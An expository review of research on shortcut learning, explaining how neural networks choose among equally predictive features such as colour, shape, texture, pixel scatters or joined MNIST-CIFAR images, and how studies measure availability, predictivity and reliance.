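# Which of several perfectly predictive features a neural network comes to rely on

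## When training data cannot tell two features apart

Neural networks that classify images learn from labeled examples, and often more than one property of the images goes along with the label. Photographs of cows usually show grass too, so a network could learn to identify them by the animal or by the grass. Sometimes each of two properties gives the right label for every image in the training data. The data then provide no basis for using one property rather than the other, but the trained network will still classify a new image on which they disagree. This matters when the designer intended the network to use one property in particular. The same ambiguity affects agents that learn from reward, since a single reward can fit two different goals.

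A feature, or cue, is a property that can be used to predict the label. Suppose every training image in class A is a red circle and every training image in class B is a blue square. Colour and shape are each perfectly predictive, meaning either one alone gives the correct label for every training image. A training set in which features always agree is confounded. The test images are blue circles and red squares. A blue circle is a conflict example, because its colour matches class B and its shape matches class A.

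Two colours and two shapes make four combinations. The training data give the answer for only two of them, so four rules fit the data: answer A for anything red, for anything round, only for things that are both, or for anything that is either. With three colours, three shapes and three classes, the data leave six combinations open with three possible answers each, so 729 rules fit.

Training chooses among these rules by changing the network's weights, without inspecting the rules themselves. The weights are the multipliers in the long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. They start at random values (the initialization). The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many thousands of times.

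Suppose a small model gives each image the score *a* × colour + *b* × shape, where red and circle are coded as +1, blue and square as −1, and a positive score means class A. Every training image is either a red circle, which scores *a* + *b*, or a blue square, which scores −(*a* + *b*). The usual two-class loss, cross-entropy, is therefore log(1 + e^−(*a*+*b*)) on every image. It depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it does not determine how much the model relies on each feature.

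| Rule | Colour weight *a* | Shape weight *b* | Training loss | Answer for a blue circle | Answer for a red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | B | A |
| Mostly colour | 3 | 1 | 0.018 | B | A |
| Even mixture | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | tie | tie |
| Mostly shape | 1 | 3 | 0.018 | A | B |
| Shape only | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | A | B |

The same point applies to real networks, though they are far more complicated. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* for data in which several cues always vary together. A network can reach zero training error with weights that implement a pure colour rule or with weights that implement a pure shape rule, but no single setting of the weights implements both.

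Measuring accuracy on data held back from training, the standard safeguard in machine learning, does not help here, because the held-out images are also red circles and blue squares, and all five models in the table get every one of them right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a real network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all solved the task, so accuracy on held-out images of the same kind could not show which one the network used. When the experimenters moved the objects around, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned location.

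### Predictivity, availability and reliance

Predictivity is how often a feature, used alone, gives the correct training label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) writes it as ρ = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*)), where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and *z* is the feature's value. ρ is 1 for a perfectly predictive feature and, with balanced classes, 0.5 for a useless one.

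Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. It depends on both the network and the data. The stars-and-moons network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. Location is among the most available features for such a network, because it can separate the classes by adding up the brightness of the pixels in two corners and subtracting the brightness of those in the other two. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have ruled out that solution.

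If the only evidence that colour is more available than shape is that networks end up using colour, it is circular to say they use colour because it is more available. Experimenters therefore need to measure or set availability independently of the outcome of training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how well a simple classifier could read each feature from an untrained network. Hermann and colleagues set availability when they built their data, for example by making one feature's signal larger. Outside purpose-built data, availability is hard to separate from how well a feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a measure of availability that rose as the feature became more correlated with the label.

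Reliance is how much a trained network's output changes with a feature. In the small model above, it is the weight on that feature. For real networks, Hermann and colleagues measure it over an evenly spaced grid of feature values. They compare the network's decisions with those that each feature alone would give, then subtract the reliance that the best possible classifier would show, because some reliance on a weaker feature can be correct.

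### Three situations that are easy to run together

In the red-circle data, the loss has no bearing on which feature the network uses. It does once the features make errors, even if they make equally many. Suppose colour and shape each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors, so that they disagree on 18% of images. A model that uses only colour can reach an average cross-entropy of 0.325. A model that uses both can reach 0.179 by assigning high probability to the label they agree on and equal probability to both labels when they disagree. Both models are 90% accurate, so accuracy doesn't show the difference, but the loss favours using both features. Hermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two graded, partly correlated features, each with a predictivity of 0.9, and their networks leaned towards the more available one. That preference departs from the best solution,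 though it would not if the features were perfectly confounded.

A less predictive feature can also beat a more predictive one. Hermann and Lampinen held a hard-to-extract feature at a predictivity of 0.9 and varied an easy one; by the time the easy feature reached 0.8, the network already relied on it more. Here the choice has a cost, since the network gets more new examples wrong than it needed to. (The cost need not appear in the training loss, because a large network can memorise the examples that its main rule misses.)

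When a network relies on an easy feature instead of a more predictive one, availability has outweighed evidence. But if both features are perfectly predictive, availability may only have broken a tie, and the result doesn't show how much contrary evidence would have made the network rely on the other feature.

Papers differ on what counts as a shortcut feature. In the broad sense, it is a feature that works on the training data but is not the one the designer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the unintended feature to carry information about the label that the intended one lacks. That excludes the red-circle case, because the intended feature already predicts the label perfectly. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) argue that the strength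 of a correlation should not determine whether it counts as spurious, and that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines shortcuts by how the model performs on conflicting samples, so identifying one requires testing the trained network.

### Finding out which feature a network uses

The most direct test is to give the network conflict examples, where the features predict different labels, and see which label it outputs. Scimeca and colleagues score a network on every combination of cue values, once with labels assigned by colour and once with labels assigned by shape. If each cue has *L* values, a network that uses only colour scores 100% on the colour labels and 1/*L* on the shape labels.

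This works well with geometric figures but is harder with photographs, because somebody has to create the conflict between features artificially. In the best-known attempt, published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and co-workers used software to paint the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin onto a cat. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly gave the texture's label, while people mostly gave the shape's. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the painted texture also filled the background, so it covered much more of the image than the shape did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the usual score, the share of shape answers among all answers matching either cue, does not reflect how often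 answers match neither. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any of their labels, on average only 4% of answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture, and about three in four matched neither.

Even a perfect conflict example shows only which feature influences the model more, not by how much. In the table, shape supplies a quarter of the "mostly colour" model's score on every training image, yet that model gives exactly the same answers as the "colour only" model.

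Randomizing one feature at test time comes closer to measuring reliance. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace one feature of each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, keep everything else, including the label, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy drops to 50% on a two-class task, the network was depending on that feature. Here too, accuracy can miss some reliance. When shape is randomized for the "mostly colour" model, it still classifies every image correctly, but its score falls from 4 to 2 on half of them. Shah and colleagues therefore call a network invariant to a feature only if the distribution of its output scores also stays essentially identical.

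Researchers can't change the shape of an object in a natural photograph and leave everything else the same, so they weaken a feature instead. Burgert and colleagues smoothed away fine texture and found that a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, contrary to the conflict-image result. But shuffling may do more damage overall than smoothing. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harder each operation made it to tell categories apart, then compared the two operations at levels where that effect was equal. All five of their convolutional networks then lost more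 accuracy from removing texture than from removing local shape.

This reversal is probably less clean than it looks. Jiang and colleagues also changed how shape was removed, warping the images where the earlier study had shuffled them. At one representative setting, before any matching, their networks already kept slightly less accuracy under blur (68% on average) than under warping (72%). Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how each study removed shape rather than from the matching.

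The remaining method is to examine the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. An experimenter trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a feature from these activations, and the probe's accuracy is the feature's decodability. A feature must be decodable for the network to rely on it, but the network may not use every feature that is decodable (*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, 2022). In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the trained networks with roughly 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from the word representations the networks started with, since it fell to between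 60 and 63% when these were replaced with random ones. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer read the correct answer 74% of the time on trials where the model had just given a wrong one.

Probes mislead in other ways. A powerful probe may learn the task itself, a worry that *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) traces through the earlier literature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy can mean either that the feature is absent or that the probe is inadequate. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that simple features also tend to leave a stronger trace in the activations than complex ones, so the feature with the strongest trace may not be the one the network relies on most. Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that their easy feature stayed fairly decodable even when it predicted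 nothing, whereas their hard one was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. When the data are confounded, a probe can also succeed by reading the wrong feature. A "shape" probe trained only on red circles and blue squares may be reading colour, so its training images have to include red squares and blue circles.

### Features nobody labelled

These tests cover only features that the experimenter thought of. A circle that just fits inside a square covers about 79% of it, so a network trained on red circles and blue squares could be counting coloured pixels. It would give the same answers on blue circles and red squares of the same width as a network that had learned shape, and only changing the sizes would reveal the difference.

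Scimeca and colleagues may have encountered a case of this with photographs of faces. They trained networks on faces in which age group, gender and ethnicity always agreed, and the networks classified new faces of that kind perfectly. None of the three cues alone could account for the accuracy, and the researchers suggest that the networks used an unlabelled cue. The networks could instead have used a majority vote among the three cues, which would also be perfect whenever the cues agree but would match any single cue only 75% of the time across all combinations. Testing the networks on faces that share an age group, gender and ethnicity could help separate the explanations, because a vote would give all such faces the same answer, while an unlabelled cue might not.

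## Contests between simple and complex features in small networks and image classifiers

Experimenters who build training data from scratch know which features predict the label, so they need to worry much less about unlabelled cues. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) built such a dataset from black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels. Each of three classes had its own scatter of pixels (even, gathered in the centre, or gathered towards the corner) and its own combination of three small symbols, such as two plus signs and a cross. Either cue alone was enough to identify the class. After training on images with both cues, a network correctly classified 96% of images with only the scatter, but 33% of images with only the symbols, which is chance level for three classes.

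The same kind of network reached 100% accuracy when trained on the symbols alone, but it needed about 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter alone. Wolnitza and Dellen used the number of passes as their measure of complexity. They trained networks on each cue separately, so this measure doesn't depend on which cue the network relies on when both are present.

Two studies from 2020 started a line of research on such contests. Shah and colleagues defined simplicity geometrically, without reference to any trained network. Hermann and Lampinen looked in untrained networks for signs of which feature the network would rely on after training.

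### Simplicity as a number of straight pieces

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to the other. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone.

Their basic features are single numbers. For the linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands along the number line, so separating them takes four thresholds with five bands and six with seven. The bands are symmetrical about zero, and the researchers also matched the spread of the two classes. As a result, neither the value of a five- or seven-band feature nor its square correlates with the label, and a network has to locate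 the bands to predict the label from that feature.

The standard dataset has 50 such features, one linear and 49 with five bands, and each predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation mixes them, so no single input to the network carries a feature by itself. In a second dataset, the simplest feature has five bands and the others have seven, which tests whether the effect depends on a linear feature.

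The third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, has 50,000 training images, each joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros are always paired with cars, and ones with trucks. No one has counted how many straight pieces a boundary between cars and trucks needs, so the digits are called "simple" by analogy with the linear feature.

### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

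Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data. When they randomized the simplest feature at test time, every network fell to guessing. When they randomized all the other features together, the answers did not change, and neither did the distribution of the scores behind them. A wide network with 2,000 hidden units gave the same result when one linear feature competed with 249 complex ones. Yet when the researchers removed the simplest feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. (They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer.)

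Four standard image classifiers behaved the same way on MNIST-CIFAR. Shah and colleagues measured how well the networks' scores separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Randomizing the photographs left this measure at 1.00, while randomizing the digits cut it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Results were similar for other pairs of digits and objects.

Although the photographs predict the label perfectly in principle, a network that relied on them would make some mistakes that a network relying on the digits would avoid. GoogLeNet, one of the four classifiers, reached 95.4% accuracy on new images when it could use only the photographs.

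Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a small four-layer network. Swapping the digits while keeping the label produced nearly 100% error, and swapping the photographs made almost no difference. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) adds a control, using joined images in which the half that the designer did not intend the network to use was sometimes the harder one. Blanking out that half left accuracy above 98% when it was harder, but reduced accuracy to about 50% when it was easier. So the networks relied on unintended features only when those features were the easier ones.

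The preference also persisted under most of the changes that Shah and colleagues made to training. They tried four activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit), two kinds of regularization, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. Starting from a network that already relied on slab features did change the result. They trained this network further on new data in which a linear feature replaced a slab feature it wasn't using. The network still relied partly on the slabs but came to use the linear feature as well, even though it could already classify the data without it. When they mixed its weights equally with random ones before the further training, it ended up relying entirely on the linear feature.

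An ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks, covers more features than a single network when the features are equally simple. On data made only of five-band features, different networks relied on different features, and combining ten networks raised test accuracy from 75% to about 95%. But when the data contained one linear feature with a predictivity of 75%, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy.

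Adversarial training directly encourages a network to use more features. It trains the network on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, and a network that relies on many features is harder to mislead. Shah and colleagues built data with ten five-band features and ten more complex seven-band features. A classifier using only the five-band features could withstand changes of size 0.30, and one using all twenty features could withstand 0.62. Networks learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25 by combining several of the simpler features. From 0.30 upwards, where they would have needed the complex features, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

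On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training made the classifiers far more robust, but Shah and colleagues report that they still relied only on the digits. (The accuracies given in support are close to 50%, under the heading "CIFAR10-Randomized". Read literally, that would mean the networks depended on the photographs, so the heading is probably a slip.)

### When the simpler feature is less reliable

In all of these contests except the ensemble test with the 75% feature, the simple feature was at least as reliable as the complex ones, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on data like the training set. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature less reliable than the complex ones by adding noise to it. For one example in ten, its value fell in a narrow range around zero and was unrelated to the class. Guessing is right half the time on those examples, so the feature has a predictivity of 95%.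 The other 49 features had seven bands each and were perfectly predictive.

Networks reached about 95% on new examples and fell to chance when the linear feature was randomized. The researchers had searched 180 combinations of training settings for the best result, and networks trained on the slab features alone reached about 100% with the same 40,000 examples. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had memorised many of the examples they could not classify from the linear feature. Memorisation may not have stopped them from learning the slab features, however. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that prevented memorising, networks stayed at 95% on both training and test data even after ten million updates. But a penalty that strong could also have made the slabs harder to fit.

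Hermann and Lampinen ran a similar contest with 32-bit inputs. Half of the input carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. As with the slabs, neither bit alone correlates with the label. As described earlier, the network relied more on the easy feature even though it was less predictive, with a predictivity of 0.8 against 0.9 for the hard one.

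With those numbers, the two features disagree on 26% of inputs, and the hard one is right in 69% of those cases. Following the easy feature when they disagree is therefore a mistake, and the 256 training examples are enough to avoid it. The relevant half of the input contains only 120 pairs of bits. The XOR of the right pair would match about 230 of the labels, while the XOR of a wrong pair would match about 128, so a program that tried every pair would easily find the right one.

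The same thing can happen with images. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on MNIST-CIFAR images in which the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it only 95% of the time. They grouped the test images by digit and photograph. In the worst group, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples) gave the photograph's label less than 1% of the time. This case is weaker than it first appears, because even a network that learns the photographs will misread some new ones. If GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy is a fair guide, the digit and the photograph were about equally useful in practice.

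A large enough gap in reliability does change the outcome. Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of their images a scatter that belonged to the wrong class. Networks with 100 hidden units classified 85% of the symbol-only images and 77% of the scatter-only images correctly, so they had learned both cues. They reached only 87% on images like those they had trained on, although following the symbols alone would have given 100%.

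| Simpler feature | Predictivity | More complex feature | Predictivity | What the network relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear number | 95% | 49 seven-band numbers | 100% | Linear number only |
| One linear feature of a bit string | 80% | XOR of two bits | 90% | Mostly the linear feature |
| Handwritten digit | 95% | Photograph of a car or truck | 100% | Digit, almost entirely (SGD) |
| Scatter of pixels | 77% | Combination of symbols | 100% | Both |

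The amount of data probably matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, once a more complex rule avoids enough errors to justify its added complexity. Networks followed that sequence on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark. If this holds generally, networks might stop favoring the 95% feature when trained on many more than 40,000 examples. More data would not help if the training set were fully confounded, because a perfectly predictive shortcut makes no errors for a more complex feature to correct.

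### Predicting the winner from an untrained network

Straight pieces are easy to count for a slab but not for a shape or a texture. Hermann and Lampinen measured how well a linear classifier could decode a feature from the upper-layer activations of an untrained network. This measure works for any feature with known labels.

Their images each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, rotated and placed at random. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Before training, colour was the most decodable feature, and a linear classifier could decode it perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape was the second most decodable and texture the third, but all three could be decoded well above chance.

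The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of the features always agreed. To measure how decodable each feature was afterwards, they trained linear classifiers on images in which the features varied independently, so that one feature could not be mistaken for the other. When colour and shape were paired, colour was nearly perfectly decodable and shape much less so. When shape and texture were paired, shape was more decodable than texture. In both cases, the feature that was more decodable after training had also been more decodable in the untrained networks.

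This is encouraging but limited evidence that decodability at initialization predicts which feature wins. Hermann and Lampinen did not pair colour with texture, so the images supply only two contests, and random guessing would predict both winners one time in four. They also judged the winner by decodability after training, not by the networks' answers to conflict examples. A feature that is easier to decode before training could remain easier to decode afterwards even if the network did not use it. There is stronger evidence of selection in the losing features. Shape became less decodable than in the untrained network when it lost to colour, and so did texture, in one layer, when it lost to shape.

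The researchers tested reliance directly in the XOR experiment, which fills part of the gap. Before training, a linear classifier could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not read the hard one at all. In a run where the easy feature's predictivity was only 0.65, the network still learned it first. Reliance on it rose early, then declined as the network learned the hard feature.

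The ranking itself should not be carried over to other images. Hermann and Lampinen found shape ahead of texture, whereas the best-known conflict test on ImageNet classifiers found texture ahead of shape. Part of that difference may come from the tests, but the features also differ. "Texture" in the 2020 study meant one of ten artificial patterns, and its decodability depended on how the researchers drew them. (Scimeca and co-workers later ranked a larger set of cues using conflict examples.)

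### What remains of the losing feature

Shah and colleagues describe networks as completely invariant to the losing features, whereas Hermann and Lampinen describe the losing feature as suppressed but often still partly decodable. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the network's output and the second its internal activations. The same network can show both, as in the experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues. Their SGD-trained networks almost never followed the photograph when it conflicted with the digit, but when the researchers retrained only the last layer, on data where the digit no longer helped, accuracy in the worst group rose from under 1% to 71%.

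*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the complex feature can be decoded with high accuracy if the simple one is not perfectly predictive, or if the two differ less in complexity than they do in MNIST-CIFAR. When neither condition holds, the complex feature can be only partly recovered. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), retraining the last layer on a version of MNIST-CIFAR raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, well short of the 88% baseline. The network could still distinguish broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, with 97% accuracy, so it lacked the finer distinction. Yunis's probe distinguished cars from trucks with a similar accuracy, 65%, using the middle layers of five networks that mostly relied on the digits.

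Those networks may not have learned anything about cars and trucks. Random weights preserve a good deal of information about an image, and a probe may be able to extract it from an untrained network. Yunis adds that the probe was nearly as large as the original network, which probably inflated its accuracy. Comparing each probe's accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network, as Hermann and Lampinen did for shape and texture, would show how much training added.

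"Suppressed" also covers two different outcomes. Shape was readable from the untrained network and became less readable when the network was trained with colour as a competing feature. XOR was not readable at the start, so there was nothing to suppress, and when the easy feature won, the network never computed XOR. Hermann and Lampinen checked this with a more powerful, nonlinear classifier and four times as many examples, which did only slightly better at reading XOR. They could still read single input bits from the final hidden layer with about 80% accuracy, even bits from the half of the input the network wasn't using. The layer therefore kept some of the information needed to compute XOR, but not XOR itself. Shah and colleagues did not probe their networks, but slab features seem more likely to behave like XOR than like shape.

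### Exceptions with other optimizers

Recent work departs most from the 2020 results on the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Shah and colleagues found complete reliance on the simplest feature with both SGD and Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the update for each weight separately. Vasudeva and colleagues report that networks trained with Adam are less prone to this bias. In their MNIST-CIFAR test, Adam raised accuracy in the worst group from under 1% to 14%, but these networks still followed the digit in most conflicts.

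The disagreement may come from the random rotation that Shah and colleagues applied to their synthetic data and Vasudeva and colleagues did not. Rotation doesn't affect plain gradient descent, but Adam treats each input's weights separately and could benefit when a feature has its own inputs. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different complex features.

In a second experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues put a small red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green patch on images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours at test time. A network that relied only on the patch would get every test image wrong. The SGD-trained network got 67% right and the Adam-trained one 86%, so both relied on the digit more often than on the patch, even though the patch had predicted the label perfectly in training.

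This may still be consistent with a simplicity bias. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, which suggests that it had learned a nearly linear rule combining the patch with pixels from the digit. The bias here seems to be towards a simple rule, which can draw on more than one feature. The slab experiments could not distinguish this from a bias towards a simple feature, because a linear rule could use only one of the features.

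Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case where the optimizer affects which feature a network relies on. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that identified the digit. When the pixel and the digit disagreed, a network trained with SGD more often predicted the digit's label, while one trained with Muon more often predicted the pixel's. Muon is a newer optimizer that makes updates equally large in every direction of a weight matrix. It is also not a general remedy for reliance on simple features, since Yunis found that it did not lead a network to use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

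The SGD result is hard to reconcile with a definition of simplicity based on straight pieces. A linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly using the pixel, so by that definition no feature could be simpler, yet the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD did worse on the digits and Muon overtook it. Brightness doesn't change the number of straight pieces, so it must affect availability in some other way.

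### From artificial features to natural images

Artificial features are useful for showing that a network prefers one feature over another and that the labels don't force this preference. The experimenter sets how predictive each feature is, and can remove one to check that the network could have learned the other. This is probably why researchers still use MNIST-CIFAR. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls it an established benchmark and uses it to test networks that learn without labels.

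But these experiments give little evidence of how often such complete reliance occurs outside the laboratory. Slabs and XOR are extreme choices because a network gains nothing from learning only part of the pattern. Although a cow's full shape is hard to recognise, its legs, horns and outline each give some evidence of the label. The joined images also keep the two features in separate regions, whereas an animal's shape and colour occupy the same pixels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* accepts that networks can fail to represent predictive features in constructed examples, but finds that in many practical cases they represent the intended feature well even when they rely on another.

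*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias mostly rely on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one for natural images based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are the fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) applies the same division to real texture images, including photographs of textiles. Networks relied on a few low-frequency components, although the many high-frequency ones together predicted the label better. Networks could learn from the high frequencies when the low ones were removed from the training images.

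That result matches the main pattern of the slab experiments, in data not designed to produce it. The comparison is looser, because the researchers had to estimate how predictive each group of frequencies was, and the group the network relied on also had fewer components. A network might rely on low frequencies because they are few, because they are strong, or because they allow a simpler decision boundary, and an experimenter cannot change one of these in natural images while holding the others fixed.

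## Experiments that vary ease of extraction and reliability separately

In artificial data, an experimenter can make a feature easier to extract without changing how often it predicts the right label. Hermann and colleagues varied these two properties separately, with one setting for predictivity and two for availability, their term for ease of extraction.

### Two features with separate controls

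Each example begins as two numbers: *c*, the core feature the designer intends the network to use, and *s*, the possible shortcut. Both come from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The classes overlap less as μ moves further from zero, and μ alone determines the predictivity ρ through the formula μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of about 1.28. Within each class the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6, so they tend to indicate the wrong class on the same examples.

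The network receives *s* and *c* combined into a list of 100 values, the sum *A* · *s* · *u* + *B* · *c* · *v*, where *u* and *v* are random directions and *A* and *B* are the features' amplifications. The input contains nothing else, so a network can recover even a weakly amplified feature exactly, though it needs larger weights to give that feature the same influence. The other way to change availability is nesting, in which a feature first passes through one or more random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo.

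Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's from just above chance to 0.9. They amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core feature. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and was trained on 3,200 examples.

They then tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of *s* and *c* and calculated two quantities:

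reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* · sign(*s*)| − |Σ *ŷ* · sign(*c*)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here *n* is the number of test points, and *ŷ* is 1 if the network predicts the positive class and 0 if it predicts the other. Reliance is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that weighs them equally. The optimal classifier comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that gives the best possible boundary for distributions of this kind.

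A network with a positive bias relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still rely more on the core feature. When the two features are equally predictive, the optimal classifier's reliance is 0, so a positive bias does mean that the network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier relies heavily on the core feature, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 would then have a reliance of about −0.17, so it would still depend more on the core feature.

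### Availability against predictivity

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more amplified one. Hermann and colleagues report that a large enough difference in amplification also made networks prefer the shortcut when it was the less predictive feature. The pattern held when the researchers changed the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8.

Nesting had a similar effect. With equal amplification, networks favoured a less deeply nested feature over one nested under several random layers. This agrees with the earlier XOR experiment by Hermann and Lampinen. The effect of amplification is more surprising because amplification, like the brightness of the pixel added to MNIST digits, doesn't change the number of straight pieces that a boundary needs.

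The bias also depended on the network's design. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers. With equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than an otherwise identical linear network. Linear networks showed little bias, and one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The paper's mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks supports this finding. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that linear networks can also favour a shortcut when most of the training examples share it and the examples within each group vary enough.

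### What changes when features are only 90% predictive

These features are not perfectly predictive, so the training data contain some evidence about how to weigh them. When both have a predictivity of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.6, they point to different labels on about 12% of examples, or nearly 400 of the 3,200. A classifier that weighs them equally is right 92.4% of the time, against 90% for either feature alone. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 instead, the best possible accuracy is 90.7%, against 90% for the core feature alone and 85% for the shortcut alone.

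Relying on the amplified feature is a mistake, though it lowers accuracy by at most about six percentage points in these examples. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show which of several perfectly predictive features a network would rely on.

A nonlinear network that relies on an easily extracted feature over a more reliable one probably also favours it when both are equally reliable. The result for linear networks doesn't carry over to equally reliable features. In the model from the red-circle example, the score is *a* × colour + *b* × shape. If colour is coded as ±*k* instead of ±1, each step of gradient descent changes *a* by *k* times as much as *b*. If both weights start at zero, *a* stays *k* times as large as *b*, and colour contributes *k*² times as much as shape to every score, or 4,096 times as much when *k* = 64.

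When the classes overlap, by contrast, the loss has a single minimum, where the weights compensate for the amplification. A linear model approaches this minimum if it is trained long enough. The linear networks' lack of bias may therefore depend on the features being imperfect predictors. If the features were perfectly predictive, even a linear model would rely more on the amplified one.

### Size in an image

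For images, Hermann and colleagues varied size in place of amplification. Each image showed a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut feature set the circle's colour, and the core feature set the square's. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on images in which the circle had one to five times the area of the square. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

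In an earlier experiment, reported in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) used size in data where the features were perfectly predictive. They drew ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Every dataset had five classes. Each class combined two features that appeared in no other class, so either feature was enough to identify it. They trained ResNet-18 on these images, then tested it on images that combined features from different classes.

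The networks more often relied on the features that covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed, and they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture as such. The swap makes it much easier to tell why a network relied on a feature, because the same feature can be preferred or not depending on its size. Wolff and Wolff also tested perfectly predictive features, which the 2023 experiments did not.

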